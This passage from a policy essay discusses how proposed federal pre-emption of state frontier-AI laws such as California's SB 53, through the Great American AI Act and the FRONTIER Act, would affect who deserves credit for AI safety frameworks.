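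John Bailey reviews the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and judges mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument implies a division of credit close to the one in SB 53's findings, in which developers make commitments and the states hold them to those commitments. His support is notable because the American Enterprise Institute is a free-market think tank, where SB 1047 would have been much harder to defend.

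### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal law. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that pre-empting these laws still generally takes an act of Congress.

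Several proposals for such an act appeared in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. But it would require developers to write frameworks, review them every year and publish material changes within 30 days. These duties "closely track the state laws", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

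Obernolte and other members replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill's auditing provisions and "narrower preemption".

Pre-emption could therefore reduce or increase the credit California deserves. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with anything comparable, SB 53 would have protected company frameworks for only a year or two, and legislators could claim little credit for making them last. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 might lose its legal force while its design spread nationwide, with audits added. The state laws may even have made a federal law more likely, because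 companies that face three sets of rules have more reason to ask for a single set.

Congress may not pass a law at all. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the administration, which prefers light regulation, could veto any bill.

The companies' credit also depends on what they do about federal law. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that it was more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure what models can do. Anthropic asks only that federal rules be at least as strong as the state laws they replace. Americans for Responsible Innovation sets a stricter condition, that a federal law meet a list of minimum requirements, including independent assurance, before displacing any state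 law on frontier AI. A developer that helped invent the frameworks and then helped Congress cancel the duty to follow them would have a much weaker claim to credit for the safeguards that California wrote into law.
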